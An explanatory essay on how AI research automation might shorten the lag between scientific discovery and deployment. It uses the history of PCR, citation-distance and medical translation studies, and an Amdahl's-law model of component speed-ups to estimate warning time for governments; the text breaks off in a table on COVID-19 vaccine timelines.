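# Could AI research automation shorten the lag between discovery and deployment?

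## What the lag is, where it starts and ends, and why it matters for warning

The lag between discovery and deployment is the time between a scientific finding and the first practical use of something that depends on it. For many technologies it has lasted years, and often decades. Economists study the lag to learn what public spending on research returns, and how soon. Governments also care about it because a long lag gives them warning of a dangerous technology. Papers and then prototypes appear before anyone can put the result to serious use, so officials have time to prepare.

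AI systems now do some of the work that takes up those years. A forecaster who advises a government on dangerous technologies therefore has to estimate how much of the lag AI can remove, and how much notice would remain. This is hard to estimate because AI speeds up some of the work a great deal and some of it hardly at all, and because the length of the lag depends heavily on which events are counted as its start and end.

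Watching foreign research for this kind of notice is an established branch of intelligence work. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has had a Technology Warning Division to report, as early as possible, any technical development that could undermine American military superiority. The agency requested the study that became the National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005). Its committee judged that during the Cold War the United States often anticipated jumps in enemy capability in time to counter them, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that surprise was always possible. A later study of US Army research, the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), compares monitoring technical signals to a smoke alarm, because it gives an organisation time to react before the full shock arrives. It uses the term "temporal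 surprise" for cases where a group develops a technology faster than others anticipated, and gives British radar in 1940 as its example. Germany knew the principle, having radar of its own, but was hurt by how far the British had got with it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the worry about AI with a thought experiment in which the history of the century after 1925 runs ten times faster. The interval between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb shrinks from years to around 200 days, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think at their normal speed, as if they were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The tenfold figure is a supposition, and it is hard to apply to the bomb because much of the wartime effort went into building plants to produce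 uranium and plutonium, which takes more than thinking. The essay predicts uneven gains, larger in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### From a hot spring to a laboratory product

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Doctors use it to diagnose infections, and forensic laboratories use it to match samples from crime scenes. Part of its history begins in 1964, when the microbiologist Thomas Brock stopped at Yellowstone National Park during a long car trip and came across a ranger giving a talk beside a hot pool full of blue-green algae. Bates tells the story in *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs*, written for the US National Science Foundation, which gave Brock's team a three-year grant to study the springs.

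In 1966 Brock and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, found a bacterium in the scalding water of Mushroom Spring. *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile* (Brock and Freeze, 1969) described it as a new organism that grew best at 70 °C and tolerated up to 79 °C. Brock and Freeze also deposited samples in a public collection, from which other laboratories could order cultures at little or no cost. In *Decades on, bacterium's discovery feted as paragon of basic science* (Devitt, 2013), Brock says he "wouldn't have predicted" what came of the discovery.

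The next link was a heat-resistant DNA polymerase. Every cell uses DNA polymerases to build new strands of DNA, and a bacterium that lives in near-boiling water needs one that survives the heat. In 1976 Alice Chien and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati isolated such an enzyme from *Thermus aquaticus* as part of a master's project. Ishino and Ishino write in *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology* (2014) that nobody at the time foresaw how famous the enzyme would become.

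Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, had the idea for PCR while driving one night in April 1983. Heat separates the two strands of a DNA molecule. As the mixture cools, short synthetic pieces of DNA called primers attach at either end of the target stretch, and a polymerase extends each primer along its strand. Each round doubles the number of copies, so thirty rounds turn one copy into 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Mullis thought the idea was so simple that someone must have tried it already, but he searched the literature and found no record of it.

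*The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) gives an almost month-by-month account of what happened next. Mullis's first experiment, on 8 September 1983, failed. That December he saw what he thought was a first success, but several senior colleagues doubted it, and a poster at the company's scientific meeting in June 1984 drew little interest. A larger team obtained reliable results on 14 November 1984. Cetus filed for a patent on 28 March 1985, and the first paper appeared in *Science* on 20 December 1985.

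The method in that paper used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, not one from a Yellowstone organism. The heating step destroyed the enzyme, so someone had to add more in every cycle. To solve this, the Cetus team tested several heat-loving species and chose *Thermus aquaticus*, which was already in the public collection. Purifying its polymerase took three weeks of overtime. With this enzyme, a machine could run the whole reaction unattended. In November 1987, a joint venture between Cetus and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer began selling a reagent kit and the machines. The venture's net sales rose from $4 million to $26 million within two years. In 1991, more than a thousand scientific papers cited the original PCR publications.

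### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of the lag in this story depends on which start and end points you choose. The table gives it in years for four possible starting points and three possible end points.

| Start | Patent filing (March 1985) | Kit and machines on sale (November 1987) | Over a thousand citing papers in a year (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the bacterium (April 1969) | 16 | 18½ | about 22 |
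| Isolation of the enzyme (1976) | about 9 | about 11 | about 15 |
| Mullis's idea (April 1983) | 2 | 4½ | about 8 |
| First paper on PCR (December 1985) | already filed | 2 | 5 to 6 |

Even the starting points can be disputed. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont sued Cetus, arguing that scientists in Gobind Khorana's laboratory at MIT had described PCR in the 1970s. The US patent office found the earlier papers too vague to have made PCR obvious, and in 1991 a jury agreed. If DuPont had won, a historian might fairly date the idea more than a decade earlier, which would make the lag that much longer.

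A long lag gives warning only from the point at which somebody could have seen where the work was heading. The longest lag in the table, the more than eighteen years between the 1969 paper and the product, is the least useful for warning. Nothing in the paper pointed towards copying DNA, so a government that read it on the day it came out would have learned nothing about what was coming. Cetus had already had the idea for two and a half years when outsiders got their first public account of PCR, at a meeting of human geneticists in October 1985. The product went on sale about two years later.

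Forecasting therefore needs fixed terms. A discovery is the first record, public or internal, of a finding that a later application depends on. An application is a product or method that does a practical job. Deployment is the first real use of the application outside research, whether or not anyone announces it. For PCR, the launch of the kit stands in for deployment, because the date of a first use, unlike that of a product launch, often goes unrecorded. The lag is the time between a stated start and a stated end, and a figure without both is hard to interpret.

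Adoption, the spread of an application after its first use, is often confused with the lag. The National Research Council repeated an estimate that the car took 100 years to reach half of the global market, the telephone 75 and electricity 50. These adoption times matter much less for a weapon, since one user may be enough to do the damage.

Chain length is the number of intermediate steps between a basic finding and an application. Researchers often count it in citations, as the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did in a study of patents and scientific papers. As Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains, a paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1, a paper one citation further back has a distance of 2, and so on. If the 1976 enzyme paper cited the 1969 description of the bacterium, the description would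 have a distance of 2 from any patent that cited the enzyme paper but not the description. Jones put the typical time from research to practical use at a couple of decades.

A component is one part of the lag, such as unnoticed waiting, desk research, experiments, approval or production. The PCR story has several different components. The enzyme sat in the literature for about nine years because nobody had a use for it. The experiments took fourteen months from the first failure to the first reliable result. The patent application was late partly because the person the company's lawyer wanted to finish drafting it was on maternity leave for most of the summer of 1984. Getting from the joint venture to a product on sale took almost two more years. An AI system that reads and reasons quickly might have saved months on the drafting. Its effect on the nine years of waiting is less clear, unless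 it had also invented PCR and so given the enzyme a use.

### Shorter lags, more findings, earlier dates

AI could change such a story in different ways, which are easy to confuse because all of them look like "faster progress".

AI research automation could shorten the lag for each finding. If Cetus had gone from idea to product in two years, the kit would have reached the market in the spring of 1985, before outsiders had heard of the method.

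AI research automation could also raise the number of findings. If ten companies had each had an idea of this kind in 1983 and each had needed four and a half years, the lags would have been no shorter, but anyone keeping watch would have had to follow ten developments with the same staff.

AI research automation could instead make a capability arrive earlier without shortening the lag. If Mullis had had his idea in April 1977 and development had taken just as long, the kit would have gone on sale in late 1981. A plan that assumed no such product before the late 1980s would still have failed.

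An application's arrival date equals its discovery date plus the lag, so an early arrival could result from an earlier discovery, a shorter lag, or both. If findings come at a steady rate, the number in development equals the findings per year multiplied by the average lag in years. For example, a field that produces ten worrying findings a year, each six years from use, has sixty in development at once. If AI halves the lag and triples the findings, that number rises to ninety, and the people watching them have three years for each instead of six.

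Published forecasts often concern only one of these changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This forecast concerns the rate of progress, and so dates. It does not imply that the time from any one finding to its use would fall by two thirds, because a field can also move faster by pursuing more findings at once.

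### What AI research automation means

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do research, such as reading the literature, proposing ideas, writing code, proving theorems, planning experiments and analysing results. Some of this research is on AI itself. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI developers and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the developers' own research.

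AI research gets special attention because the systems it produces can also be used to do the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a possible loop in which AI systems produce software improvements, which lead to more capable systems, which produce further improvements. It also raises the possibility that human and institutional responses will not speed up to match. Some difficulties in doing the research slow the loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers have to work with ambiguous goals and that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

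### The steps of an estimate

All of this makes a single speed-up figure for "research" nearly useless to someone who has to advise on warning. A forecaster does better to build the estimate up from its parts:

1. Measure the lag in past cases that resemble the one at issue, and state the start and end point each time. PCR is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded.
2. Split the lag into components, and note which of them ran in parallel.
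3. Judge how many times faster each component runs with AI than without it. This is its speed-up factor, and the evidence for it is much better for some components, such as writing software, than for others.
4. Recombine the shortened components into a new total. The slow ones now dominate it, and the bottleneck among them limits what any further speed-up elsewhere can save.
5. Convert the new lag into warning time, which runs from the first sign that decision-makers can observe to the moment the capability is usable, and compare that with the time they need to respond.
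6. Monitor the signs that would show the estimate to be wrong, and revise it when they appear. Speed-up factors for AI go out of date quickly, so the third step needs repeating more often than the rest.

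## How long the lag has been, and how it grows with the length of the chain

The first step of the estimate is to measure past lags, and researchers can use citations to do this for millions of cases at once. Papers and patents are dated and cite earlier work, so a researcher can trace a patent's references back to the science behind the invention and count the years between them.

### Counting the links from papers to patents

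Ahmadpoor and Jones published their study of citation distance as *The dual frontier* in the journal *Science* in 2017. They started with 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. Every patent has to cite the "prior art" behind it, which, as Kellogg Insight explains, can be an earlier patent or a published paper. Ahmadpoor and Jones used these references in four steps:

1. They matched the scientific references in patents to records of the papers. Each match puts both the paper and the patent at distance 1.
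2. They followed citations from those papers back to earlier ones, adding 1 to the distance at each link.
3. They followed citations among patents in the same way. A patent that cites no paper, but does cite a patent at distance 1, gets a distance of 2.
4. They kept moving outwards until they could reach no more papers or patents.

For a paper *p* that no patent cites directly, the rule is:

D(*p*) = 1 + the smallest D among the papers that cite *p*

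A paper at distance 6 connects to a patent through five other papers, and a patent at distance 6 connects to a paper through five other patents. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent, and 61% of the patents connected to an earlier paper. The typical distance was two to four links.

The delay grew with the distance. At distance 1, the paper preceded the patent by 6.66 years on average. At distance 6, the mean delay was 19.62 years for papers, counting forward to the nearest patent, and 22.70 years for patents, counting back to the nearest paper. Six links thus took only about three times as long as one.

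Computer science papers were close to patents, while mathematics papers were the furthest from them of any science. AI systems have made some of their most striking discoveries in mathematics, so many of those results start far from any invention. A proof that bears directly on a working cryptographic system is an exception.

Ahmadpoor and Jones measured distance as the shortest citation path between a paper and a patent, but an idea may have taken a longer one. If a patent on an unrelated process cited the 1969 description of the hot-spring bacterium in a list of heat-tolerant organisms, the description would have a distance of 1, even though the route from it to PCR would have as many steps as before. Similarly, when an invention needs several findings, the shortest path leads to the one nearest in citations, but the inventor had to wait for the last one to arrive. It is hard to predict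 how using the shortest path affects the measured delay, because a path with few links can still span decades.

### More steps but fewer years

Data from medicine can help check whether the number of links determines the wait. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, sorted 20 million PubMed articles by whether they concerned cells and molecules, animals and other complex organisms, humans, or some combination of these. Weber then counted how many citation generations and how many years separated each article from the nearest later article that was about humans only.

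| Subject of the article | Share that reached a human study | Mean steps | Mean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and other complex organisms | 20% | 2.46 | 10.40 |
| Cells and molecules | 38% | 3.08 | 8.74 |
| Animals and cells | 39% | 2.76 | 8.26 |
| Animals, cells and humans | 43% | 2.22 | 5.81 |
| Humans only | 19% | 1.12 | 5.69 |

Cell research was more steps away from human studies than animal research was, but it reached them about a year and eight months sooner. It averaged 2.8 years per step, compared with 4.2 for animal research. Chain length alone therefore does not determine the lag, and a forecaster also needs to know how quickly people in a field use each other's results.

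The comparison is weaker than it looks. Weber's "animal" category includes plants and veterinary medicine as well as laboratory mice, and much of that work was never meant for human patients. The citation data were also incomplete. PubMed drew them from an archive of free articles that held 17.1% of the cell papers and only 5.5% of the animal papers. When most citing articles are missing, the first recorded citation tends to come late, and this probably affected animal research more. In the bottom row of the table, a human study took 5.69 years on average to reach another human study, even with no gap between laboratory and patient to cross, which suggests how large the distortion could be. Weber accepts that a fuller database might show shorter paths or less time.

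Most findings move towards patients through intermediate work. Of all citations, 54% ran between articles in the same category, 36% between neighbouring categories, and only 10% between opposite ones, such as from a purely human study to one on animals.

The averages in the last two columns cover only the papers that reached a human study. In Weber's data, four in five animal papers and three in five cell papers never did. Perhaps two in five new cell papers, then, will lead to a human study, and those that do will take about nine years on average. A treatment takes longer still, and Weber regards the time to a human study as a lower bound on the time to clinical use.

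Because of this kind of selection, an analyst who raised an alarm at every cell paper would be wrong most of the time, and officials would learn to ignore the alarms. Limiting alarms to promising papers would help less than one might hope. In an earlier medical study that Weber cites, only a quarter of the promising papers had led to a clinical trial after twenty years.

### Why the averages disagree

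Other researchers have obtained quite different figures for the time from paper to patent. *Assessing the Influence of ERC-funded Research on Patented Inventions* (Munari, Righi and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,671 projects funded by the European Research Council (ERC), which pays for basic research across Europe. It found 34,513 patent applications that cited papers from these projects. The applications were filed an average of 3.69 years after the papers they cited, although the report elsewhere gives 3.07 years for what appears to be the same interval.

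The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, reports a much longer lag. Its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* puts the average time between a scientific article's publication and its first citation in a patent at ten years.

| Source | What the average covers | Span of the data | Mean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munari and colleagues | Patent applications citing papers from ERC projects | About 12 years | 3.69 |
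| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Papers and patents at distance 1 | Several decades | 6.66 |
| WIPO | A paper's first citation in a patent | About five decades | 10 |

The gap probably comes from how long each group of researchers could wait for citations to appear. The choice between first citations and all citations does not explain it. A paper's first citation comes before its others, so WIPO's figure would be the shortest of the three if all else were equal.

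The oldest ERC projects began in 2007, and Munari and colleagues used a patent database from November 2021. A paper from 2012 that will get its first patent citation in 2030 does not appear in their average at all. Statisticians call this truncation, and its effect can be large. Suppose that every paper has the same chance each year of receiving its first patent citation, and that the true average wait is μ years. If a researcher follows each paper for *T* years and averages the waits that ended in that time, the expected result is:

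observed mean = μ − *T* / (e^(*T*/μ) − 1)

If the true average lag is ten years, the observed mean is 3.5 years with an eight-year window and 4.8 with a twelve-year window. WIPO's ten years and the ERC figure of 3.7 could therefore describe much the same process, measured over windows of different lengths. The example doesn't prove this, because ERC grants go to a selected group of scientists whose work may attract inventors sooner than most, and real citation rates vary from year to year.

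The ERC data show clear signs of truncation. Patents had cited work from 52% of the projects in the 2007 to 2013 funding programme, but from only 28.7% of those that started between 2014 and 2016. The share falls from 61% for projects that started in 2009 to 26% for those that started in 2016. Munari and colleagues attribute this to the shorter time available for newer projects to be cited, and expect them to catch up. Patent offices also keep applications secret for 18 months after filing, so the most recent ones can't be counted.

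Truncation makes it hard to tell whether AI has shortened the lag, because it looks like acceleration. In 2027, an economist studying papers published since 2023 will find no lag longer than four years. Compared with a historical average of six or ten years, the lag would seem to have fallen sharply just as AI systems entered the laboratory, even if it had not changed.

An economist can correct for this by comparing, across years, the share of papers that received a patent citation within a fixed period, such as three years. For papers from 2024, the three years run to the end of 2027, and the secrecy period then delays publication of the last applications until the middle of 2029. Patent citations therefore cannot yet show whether the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have changed the lag, and a forecaster who needs an answer sooner has to look at the separate parts of the work.

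These studies support a starting estimate of roughly four to ten years between a paper and a patent that cites it directly, though the lower end is probably too low. For a paper six citation links from a patent, about twenty years is reasonable. Both estimates assume that a patent eventually follows.

### What happens before and after the patent

A lag that ends at a patent leaves out the later development of inventions that succeed, and it includes many inventions that never reach a user. Cetus filed for its patent on PCR more than two and a half years before the kit went on sale. The European Research Council (2025) surveyed grantees who had reported patent applications from their funded work. They had used their inventions commercially in about 44% of the cases surveyed, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New ERC report illustrates how ERC grantees commercialise their patented inventions*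 (2025). Some of the other inventions may still be used.

A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor depended on the paper. WIPO notes in its discussion of methods that patent examiners add some of the citations, so the inventor may never have seen the cited work, and that applicants sometimes withhold citations for strategic reasons. Many inventions are never patented, and patenting rates vary between industries and countries. This gap is especially a problem for forecasting dangerous technologies, because a government laboratory working on a weapon has good reason to avoid the public patent system.

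Tracing citations in the ERC data also misses many patent applications, which affects how much warning papers give. Munari and colleagues looked at 1,550 applications that the grantees themselves had reported as results of their projects, and only 337, or 22%, cited a paper from the same project. They suggest that the teams probably filed first and published afterwards, because an earlier paper could have destroyed the novelty that a patent requires. Cetus also filed first, nine months before the first paper on PCR.

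In such cases the patent application comes before the paper, so a study of citations misses the connection. Such studies mostly capture the slower route, in which outsiders read a paper and build on it. Only 6% of the patent applications that cited ERC papers came from the research team that had done the work. Outsiders get the least notice on the fast route, in which discoverers turn their own findings into inventions. Citation averages are therefore likely to overstate how much warning outsiders get in these cases.

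### Whether the lag has been getting shorter

Most long historical comparisons concern adoption. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) studied 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for WIPO. They define the adoption lag as the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country. They seldom had a record of the arrival, so they fitted a growth curve to figures on use, such as the number of telephones, and inferred the date from the curve's shape.

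The adoption lag averaged 41 years across all technologies and countries. The average for each technology ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to two years for 4G mobile networks. Fink and colleagues state in their summary that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000.

The second of these figures is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Only two of the 31 technologies date from after 2000, the mobile standards 3G and 4G, with average lags of seven and two years respectively. When each technology is weighted by its number of country estimates, the average lag is about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and between 16 and 17 years for those invented since. The summary's figures are close to these two averages, so it is safer to say that lags fell from about 50 years to about 15 across the middle of the twentieth century, and that mobile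 networks have since spread even faster.

The choice of starting dates accounts for some of the fall. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs in 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. But they date 2G, 3G and 4G from their first public or commercial launches, in Finland, Japan and Norway. The average of 56 years for solar power is therefore counted from something close to a discovery and includes decades of research and development, while the two years for 4G are counted from deployment.

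Much of the change has also come from developing economies, where the lag shrank by 1.22% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.68% in advanced economies. The fitted trend for advanced economies falls from about 39 years for an invention of 1820 to about 12 years for one of 2000. The slower decline in advanced economies is more relevant to a government worried about well-equipped rivals. Fink and colleagues also find a much steeper fall of 5.7% a year after 1990, but that estimate is based only on the three mobile standards and includes just twelve observations from advanced economies.

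Patent data also suggest that knowledge crosses borders faster than it used to. WIPO reports that the time before a patent receives its first citation from another country has halved over the past 50 years. In 1988 international citations took 12% longer to appear than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared. A government can no longer assume that foreign rivals will learn of an invention much later than its own engineers do. However, WIPO also describes a reversal that began in the early 2010s, apparently in biopharmaceuticals, and that made the spread of knowledge 25% slower at its peak.

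ChatGPT is the extreme case, with users in virtually every country within days of its release by OpenAI in November 2022. Fink and colleagues note that the United States' share of traffic to generative AI fell from more than 70 percent at launch to around 25 percent a month later. The telegraph and the car each took about four decades to reach countries around the world. WIPO attributes the difference to the internet, which was already in place, whereas new crops and energy technologies still take many years or decades to come into use.

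This comparison also depends on the date from which the lag is measured. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT runs, in June 2017. ChatGPT followed almost five and a half years later, which is well within the usual range for a paper that an invention uses directly. The few days were only the time between first use and worldwide use. Governments can therefore no longer expect slow adoption to give them extra time after the release of software that runs over the internet. Adoption figures for such products begin at launch, so they can't show whether the research and development before it now takes fewer years.

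## Splitting the lag into parts and calculating what a speed-up saves

To estimate how much of a lag AI could remove, a forecaster has to know what happened during it. Citation data are little help, because a nine-year gap between two papers looks the same whether researchers spent it on experiments or nobody had read the first paper. Medicine offers more detail, because trials, approvals and treatment guidelines leave dated records and health funders have long wanted to know why new treatments take so long to reach patients.

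### Why the answer kept coming out at 17 years

Health researchers often say that a finding takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on medical lags and found that three had arrived at this number while measuring different things.

Balas and Boren (2000) measured the time from original research to its use in practice by adding up average times from separate studies of each phase. Grant and colleagues (2003) started with recent papers on five advances in the care of newborn babies and followed the citations back through four generations. The citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 for intravenous feeding, and 17 for each of the other three. Wratschko (2009) measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale and gave a range of 10 to 17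 years.

Slote Morris and colleagues leave open whether this is a coincidence. One explanation they offer is that citation indexes, other records and people's memories only go back a limited number of years, so studies miss longer lags and quite different studies produce similar averages below that limit. They also warn against adding up averages, because any poor estimate carries over into the total. One of the studies that Balas and Boren used gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range alone changes their 17-year estimate to a range of 17 to 23 years.

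Balas and Boren also made their own calculation, which people cite much less often. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) reports that Balas and Boren followed findings in nine clinical areas from a landmark study until they reached half of their possible use. This took 15.6 years on average, with 6.3 for the evidence to get into reviews and textbooks and 9.3 for doctors to put it into practice. All of that time came after the landmark study, so none of it was research in the usual sense.

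Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) measured the lag from a much earlier starting point. They picked treatments that a study with at least 1,000 citations had reported to be effective, then counted the years from the first paper or patent on making or isolating the substance to the earliest such study. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ran from 14 to 44 years. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, by the cancer surgeon David Gorski, quotes their results at length.

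The 24-year median combines two different groups of treatments. Those that later studies confirmed or left unchallenged had a median of 17 years. This is the fourth figure of 17 years, and its end points differ from those of the other three. Treatments that later studies contradicted, or found less effective than first reported, had a median of 44 years. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they greatly improved survival. Nobody had spent those decades developing them for that purpose, so it would be a mistake to treat all 24 years as work that a faster researcher could have finished sooner.

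### Following the work along overlapping tracks

To find out where the time goes, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, divided medical research into tracks that can run at the same time, such as laboratory research, each phase of human trials, policy and clinical practice. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible milestones to 11 that usually have a clear date, including recruitment of the first patient, patent filing, regulatory approval and first routine use in British patients.

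They count the time on a track only until work on the next one begins, so the pieces add up to the total time that passed even when tracks overlap. In their case study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery, a community study equivalent to a phase II trial began in 1984 and reported in 1991. The first large randomised trial started in 1989, so the community study counts for five years instead of seven.

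The table gives their timings in years for three of the seven cases. Amlodipine is a heart and blood-pressure drug, and olanzapine is an antipsychotic. Phase I trials test safety in small groups, phase II trials help determine the right dose, and phase III trials test effectiveness in large groups.

| Stretch | Amlodipine | Olanzapine | Aneurysm screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first human research | 3 | 4 | 0 |
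| Start of phase I to start of phase II | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Start of phase II to start of phase III | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of phase III to first research review | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Research review to first policy statement | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy statement to implementation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 |

All three reached large trials fairly quickly, in six, eleven and six years. For amlodipine and the screening programme, about three quarters of the total lag fell between the start of phase III and the first policy statement. However, the lag is measured up to a national effort to introduce the treatment in the UK, which can come long after the first use outside research. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug before any guideline recommends it. Part of the delay also arose because NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, only began issuing them around 2000.

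The table also starts counting late, because Hanney and colleagues date discovery from when researchers have defined a treatment and chosen it for testing. For olanzapine, the time to the NICE recommendation is 20 years by this count, but 28 years if counted from the earlier research. The table therefore omits much of the time in which a finding lies unused, although Hanney and colleagues suspect that avoidable delays were most common in the discovery track.

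They separate such delays from time that patients need. Some aneurysms never burst, and surgery to repair them is risky, so a screening programme could have harmed men who would otherwise have been fine. Only a large trial could show whether the programme did more good than harm. Even delays that look inexcusable in hindsight often happened because a treatment that later proved its worth had to wait behind others that had looked just as promising.

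### The components

From here on, the lag has six components: waiting unnoticed, desk research, experiments and trials, approval, production, and adoption.

A finding waits unnoticed while it is on record but nobody is developing it, as happened to the PCR enzyme. Who is involved seems to matter a great deal. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, an earlier study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis's group, reported that findings with an industry scientist among the authors reached human testing about eight times faster than others (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies probably join work that is already close to a product, so telling them about more findings might produce a much smaller speed-up. Findings that had led to no human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one afterwards.

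Desk research is work done by reading, thinking, calculating, programming and writing, and it continues after the experiments have finished. Slote Morris and colleagues cite figures for AIDS trials from 1986 to 1996, in which the median time from registering a trial to completing it was 2.6 years. Researchers then took another 1.4 years to submit a paper, and the journal took 0.8 years to publish it. The proportions had been similar a generation earlier. *Time lapse between hypothesis and publication in the medical sciences* (1975) reports that research articles from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota took about four years from idea to publication, a quarter of which was spent on editing and other processing.

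The speed of experiments and trials depends on how quickly cells grow, patients enrol and diseases run their course. Organisation also affects the lag. The Mayo Clinic gave 24 teams money, project managers and direct access to senior leaders to help them bring discoveries into practice sooner. *Transforming the practice of medicine through team science* (Pitzen, Dieter and colleagues, 2020) reports that slow patient recruitment, contract negotiations, regulation and barriers inside the clinic still delayed the teams.

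Approval is the time that regulators, ethics committees and similar bodies take to decide. American drugs of the 1980s and 1990s took about a year and a half to go from application to permission to sell, judging by figures in the review by Slote Morris and colleagues. This time can shrink without anyone working faster. During the AIDS epidemic, for example, American regulators let companies apply before they had completed large trials.

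Production covers building the capacity to make a product or deliver a service. In the analysis by Hanney and colleagues, cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49 years, and the last ten fell between the first policy statement and national implementation. The health service had too few trained therapists and had to pay to train more.

Adoption comes after deployment, so a forecast of deployment should leave it out. Medical studies of the lag usually include some adoption time, often the wait for a treatment to enter a guideline. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* examined 22 new cancer treatments that entered German guidelines between 2022 and 2024, on average about nine years after the first human trial began. The wait after publication was 1.7 years for treatments backed by a phase III trial and three years for those backed only by earlier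 trials.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose that the components follow one another, and that component *i* takes *t*ᵢ years without AI and runs *s*ᵢ times faster with it. Then:

new lag = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

The total lag in the example below is the 24-year median from Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. The split and the speed-up factors are invented for illustration, and the example assumes that production runs alongside the trials and adds no time.

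| Component | Years without AI | Speed-up factor | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting unnoticed | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Desk research | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Experiments and trials | 7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Approval and adoption | 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 24 | | 9.3 |

More than half of the original lag now runs ten times faster, but the total has fallen only 2.6-fold. Cutting the time for waiting and desk research to zero would save only another 1.3 years, leaving a lag of eight years.

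Computer scientists know this cap as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for programs that can only partly run on several processors at once. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people do with AI agents, where the agents take over the routine tasks and the novel ones still need human thought. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives a hypothetical case from chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing a design and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster, just under the limit of 1.25.

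*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the law to any number of parts, each with its own factor:

total speed-up = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Each *w* is a component's share of the original time, so this is the lag formula in another form. It is a weighted harmonic mean, and using an ordinary average instead gives badly wrong answers. In the example, the ordinary average of the factors, weighted by time, is about 6, which would cut the 24-year lag to four years, less than half the correct figure.

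Under the formula, doubling a component's speed-up factor halves the time the component still takes. In the example, doubling the factor for desk research from 10 to 20 would save three months, while doubling the factor for experiments and trials from 1.5 to 3 would save two years and four months. A forecaster therefore has much more reason to study whether AI speeds up trials by a factor of 1.5 or 3 than whether it speeds up desk research by a factor of 10 or 100.

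The weakest assumption in the example is that AI would make the wait ten times shorter. People may have ignored a finding because they missed it, which a well-read AI system could fix, or because it was useless until somebody made another discovery. If AI did nothing to shorten the wait, the new lag would be 16.5 years instead of 9.3. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely should average the lags, which gives 12.9 years. Averaging the speed-up factors of 10 and 1 first would give a factor of 5.5 and a lag of about ten years, overstating the saving.

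The formula requires stage times that add up to the total, which means the times from a single case or the means from many. Medians generally don't add up this way. In the AIDS trials, the medians for the three stages from registration to publication add up to 4.8 years, but the median for the whole period was 5.5 years.

### A case where the components did speed up

Every part of the lag was shorter for COVID-19 vaccines than for other vaccines, but by different amounts. *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines* (Mao, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) covers ten COVID-19 vaccines and eight vaccines for other diseases. The table gives the median length of each stage in years, and the stages refer to low-income and middle-income countries.

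| Stage | Other vaccines | COVID-19 vaccines | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea to first approval | 14.16 | 0.90 | 16 |
| First approval to first launch | 0.62 | 0.05 | 12 |
| First launch to 20% uptake | 7.53 | 0.92 | 8 |

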